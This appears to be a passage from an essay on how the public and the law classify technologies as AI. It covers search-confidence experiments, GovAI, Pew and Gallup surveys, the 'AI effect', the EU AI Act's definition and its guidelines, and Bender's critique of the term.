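People also use one another's answers as evidence of wider knowledge. Someone who can explain how a lock works probably knows about other mechanisms, unless they have just looked it up. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people can misjudge even their own knowledge after looking up explanations online.

In the basic experiment, one group searched the internet for explanations of things such as how a zip works, and another group answered without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain subjects unrelated to the first questions on their own. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. The difference remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content, and even when the searches found no answer.

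Fisher and colleagues also asked participants how active their brains would be while they answered the unrelated questions, in case participants had been rating how well they could explain a subject with the internet's help. People who had searched expected more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their own heads. Further experiments found no sign that searching made people more confident about everything.

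In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than participants who only read the same explanations, so the act of searching itself seems to matter.

Fisher contrasts a search that takes seconds with telephoning a knowledgeable friend or leafing through an encyclopedia. A caller is unlikely to take credit for what the friend knows, but a search engine's contribution is easier to overlook. This may be one reason few people think of search engines as intelligent, though the experiments asked people to rate themselves, not the engine.

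An AI assistant resembles both the friend and the search engine. It replies in sentences, as a person would, which could lead users to credit it with the knowledge. It also supplies a finished explanation within seconds, and users who find the explanation clear may feel they could have given it themselves.

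## How the public and the law sort the cases

Surveys can test the claim that few people call a calculator or a search engine intelligent. Pollsters, however, have mostly asked which products use artificial intelligence. The answers to these two questions can differ, since a spam filter uses AI but doesn't seem intelligent to most people.

### Google Search in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. They showed everyone the same ten products. They asked 493 of them, chosen at random, which of the products "uses artificial intelligence (AI)" and let them tick as many as they liked. The others got the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics. The table gives some of the percentages from GovAI's *Appendix B*.

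| Product | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |

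According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, all ten products used AI or machine learning. The only products that more than half of the AI group ticked were the assistants, smart speakers, driverless vehicles, social robots and drones, all of which talk or move around by themselves. Translation takes a person years to learn, yet only 29% ticked Google Translate. People seem to have judged the products by their resemblance to a person or an independent agent rather than by the difficulty of the task. This fits Zhang's later review, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms.

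A larger share of people selected Google Search when asked about machine learning (45%) than when asked about artificial intelligence, although machine learning is a branch of AI. Respondents apparently took "artificial intelligence" to mean something grander.

Carelessness lowered all the figures. Only 68% of the robotics group ticked industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots", and the analysis in GovAI's *Appendix C* implies that people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer items. The true figure for Google Search was therefore probably above 36%. But carelessness doesn't explain why so many fewer people ticked Google Search than the virtual assistants, since the products appeared in random order.

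### Spam filters, sorted emails and chatbots

No item in that survey resembled a calculator. The closest items are in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022. Respondents were first told that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". They were then asked six questions, each with four options, one of them correct, plus "not sure".

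For email, 51% correctly chose the spam filter, while 4% chose sorting by time and date. For online shopping, 64% chose recommendations and 5% chose records of previous purchases. A simple database can sort messages and store records, so people seem to distinguish these functions from AI much as engineers would. But the question format exaggerates the distinction, because someone who thought that both the recommendations and the records used AI could choose only one, and would probably choose the recommendations.

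Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Search engines got 3%. In an earlier YouGov poll, *Which technologies do Americans associate with AI*, people chose from a list of ten technologies; 20% picked robotic automation and 13% picked text-generation tools. Chatbots may have replaced robots as the standard example of AI, but the polls' different formats make the comparison rough.

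People's first association with a word does not show everything they would apply it to. Few people asked to name a bird would say "penguin", but they still count penguins as birds. Search engines have also changed since the 2018 poll, so more people might tick Google Search if it were repeated now, even if they meant the same thing by "AI". In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 60% of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure.

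Gallup (2025) reported that nearly all Americans regularly use products that use AI and that almost two-thirds don't know it. Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps* reports that Gallup asked 4,000 adults whether they had used an AI product in the past week and, separately, which of various apps and websites they had used. Most people knew that Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer knew that weather, map and streaming apps do. The conclusion that people "don't know" depends on Gallup's own view of what counts as AI.

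Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) says Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A calculator would have met this definition when offices employed clerks to add. Whether it does today depends on whether arithmetic still "normally" requires a person. A task can stop qualifying under this kind of definition simply because machines have taken it over.

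These surveys support the common impression only indirectly. People rarely associated AI with stored records or sorting, and most of those asked in 2018 did not associate it with Google Search, but none of the surveys asked whether a calculator or a search engine is intelligent.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Successful programs then became ordinary tools, and AI researchers were left with the problems they had not yet solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just computation. Turing made a similar remark about behaviour that an observer can explain.

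GovAI suggests that this AI effect might explain the low figures in the 2018 survey, because people stop thinking of a product as AI once it is commonplace. Familiarity alone is a poor explanation, since virtual assistants were also commonplace and 63% of respondents ticked them. Familiar products can also gain the AI label. The Pew Research Center survey applied it to thermostats that learn a household's heating patterns and vacuum cleaners that work out a room's layout, and 13% of thermostat owners and 14% of vacuum owners said they had such a model.

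The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin used the same name for a different effect in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They first had people rate humans and AI on 20 traits. People rated humans higher on all of them, but only slightly higher on "shared" traits, such as using logic or language, and much higher on "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality or beliefs.

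According to Stanford's business school, half of the roughly 800 people in the main experiment read an article on the AI revolution, and the other half read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher than those who had read about trees did.

This is good evidence that news about machines can change how people describe human nature. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because people can decide that personality is more essential to being human without thinking that logic takes less intelligence. The experiment also measured ratings soon after participants read a single article. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances.

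By contrast, *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when a machine has social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a humanlike mind and then rate other people as less human. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities no person could have, and people then contrasted themselves with it instead. The response seems to depend on how humanlike the machine is, which may be one reason few people feel diminished by a calculator.

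### Moving the goalposts or learning about the task

Some people consider the AI effect unfair because when a machine passes a test, critics set a harder one to keep people ahead. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments that give this view some support. Participants found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring if the researchers said that AI had made it. A defender could reply that creativity depends on how a picture is made, as Block argued about intelligence, so the label is relevant. But participants also liked the picture less, and the effects were stronger among those who believed that only humans are creative. That looks more like prejudice, though it could also be a consistent application of their belief.

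The kinder interpretation is that people learn something about the task. Deep Blue's victory gave people good reason to stop treating skill at chess as proof of general ability.

The date of an objection can help show whether a critic has changed the standard for intelligence after machines met the old one. Shannon and McCarthy explained in 1956 why a machine might pass Turing's test without thinking, decades before any machine did well at it, so repeating their objection today does not change the standard. But a critic who used to say that free conversation would prove intelligence, and now also requires a body, should explain the change. It is also fair to ask, as Hauser did, whether the critic would accept the new requirement for people.

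People stopped treating skill at arithmetic as a sign of intelligence long before electronic computers existed, so the change fairly clearly came from learning about the task, not from a wish to stay ahead of machines. The complaint about moving goalposts is stronger against some critics of language models. Critics used to object that machines could do only one thing, so a critic who now treats breadth as unimportant has changed the standard.

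### What the law means by "inference"

Legislators need a firmer boundary than public impressions provide, because companies have to know whether the rules apply to their products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. Under both, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

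The EU definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on it four days later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

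The guidelines don't mention pocket calculators, but a calculator meets several parts of the definition. It is a machine, and it has "some degree of independence of action" in the Commission's sense, because a person only types in the numbers and the device produces the total by itself. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a device that never learns from its users can still qualify. Whether a calculator counts as an AI system therefore depends mainly on the word "infers".

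In everyday English, a calculator might be said to infer 105,721 from 34,957 + 70,764. The European Commission gives the word a wider meaning that also covers how developers build the system. It names two groups of techniques:

- Machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach a goal. A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled, so nobody has to write down what makes an email spam.
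- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a system draws conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. The guidelines give the example of early medical programs that reason from a patient's symptoms.

The Act's introduction says that the definition should not cover systems that only follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". Engineers wrote every rule in an ordinary calculator, so it is almost certainly not an AI system under the Act. Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero for much the same reason. The two standards differ over a spam filter that stopped learning when it went on sale, because the law still counts it as an AI system.

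### Where the Commission draws the line

The guidelines exclude several kinds of software, and their examples are more informative than the general rule:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. Examples are a database query that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and software that calculates a population average from a survey.
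- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that programmers write in advance. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, the kind of search Deep Blue used, and a hand-written formula for scoring positions.
- Simple prediction uses a basic statistical rule. If the temperatures of the past seven days were 14, 15, 13, 16, 17, 15 and 15 degrees, such a program would take the average and predict 15 for tomorrow.
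- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation may contain machine learning, but they use it to speed up or approximate established methods.

The table applies the guidelines to the machines discussed so far. The database query, the minimax program and the use of learning in search engines are the Commission's own examples, and the other entries are interpretations of its rules.

| System | AI system in EU law? | Reason |
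|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | People wrote all its rules |
| Database query | No | It filters records by fixed criteria |
| Minimax chess program with hand-written scoring | No | It applies rules set in advance |
| AlphaZero | Yes | It learned from its own games |
| Search engine that only matches words | Probably not | It works much like a database query |
| Search engine that learns what to recommend | Yes | It learns from feedback |
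| Search engine that writes answers | Yes | It uses a language model |

Speed and scale do not affect these results. A database query falls outside the definition whether it covers a hundred customers or a billion, and so does a minimax program, however many positions it examines.

The exclusion for optimisation separates efficiency from intelligence most explicitly. One of its examples is weather forecasting software that uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds, so that a physics simulation runs faster. According to the European Commission, such changes improve a system's "computational performance" rather than adjust its decision-making "in an intelligent way". The guidelines do not define what makes an adjustment intelligent. The example also complicates Gallup's result, because someone who denied that a weather app uses AI might be right under EU law, depending on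 how the forecast was made.

Critics found the boundary unclear from the start. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the draft in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Data Protection Report wrote in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that it was unclear why expert systems were included when other rule-based systems were not.

The final text still has this problem. It says that knowledge-based AI can reason by "sorting, searching, matching" but excludes databases that sort and filter. It lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches. It presents medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, then mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". A company whose product follows hand-written rules would have trouble predicting whether it counts as AI.

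The guidelines treat many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing, which resembles the AI effect. A method's age doesn't change how it works. Linear regression, one of the old methods the guidelines exclude, learns from examples in a simple way by fitting a line to data. The criterion makes more sense as policy, since regulators have had decades to find out what harm an old method can do. The Act exists to control risks, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it.

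### Bender's objection

The linguist Emily Bender, who devised the octopus example with Alexander Koller, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. In her view, using one name for them all is part of a marketing pitch, because it suggests a single flexible learner when they are separate systems, each built for a purpose.

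She also doubts that a definition could fix this. Most definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which she considers an ill-defined idea with roots in race science. They also leave unclear whether AI must do something that only people could do before, or be able to do anything that people can do.

Bender is right that success in protein research is little evidence of whether a chatbot reasons, even if both systems have the same label. Bicycles and ferries are both vehicles, but nobody would take the speed of a ferry as evidence about bicycles. The inconsistent exclusions in EU law and the different answers about "AI" and "machine learning" in 2018 also support her. Still, useful words often cover things that work differently, as "vehicle" does, and that word is workable in traffic laws.

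Her description of separate, purpose-built systems fits Deep Blue and AlphaZero's networks much better than it fits current language models. A single model can now translate, write programs, prove theorems and learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, so flexibility is more than an illusion created by a shared name. This does not make "AI" a coherent category, since the word still covers spam filters. The misuse of IQ scores is documented, but the correlation between people's mental abilities does not depend on that misuse.

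### Why neither usage nor law settles the question

If a term is as loose as Bender says, counting how people use it cannot show what intelligence is. Survey answers also mix opinions about a word with beliefs about a product. Someone who left Google Search unticked in 2018 may have thought a learned ranking is not AI, or may not have known the ranking was learned. In the second case, the person was mistaken about Google, and would be even if most respondents agreed.

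A legal definition depends on what lawmakers want to regulate, and they can amend it. If the Commission dropped its exclusion for minimax chess programs, the companies that sell them might have to reconsider their legal position, but the programs would still choose the same moves by the same method.
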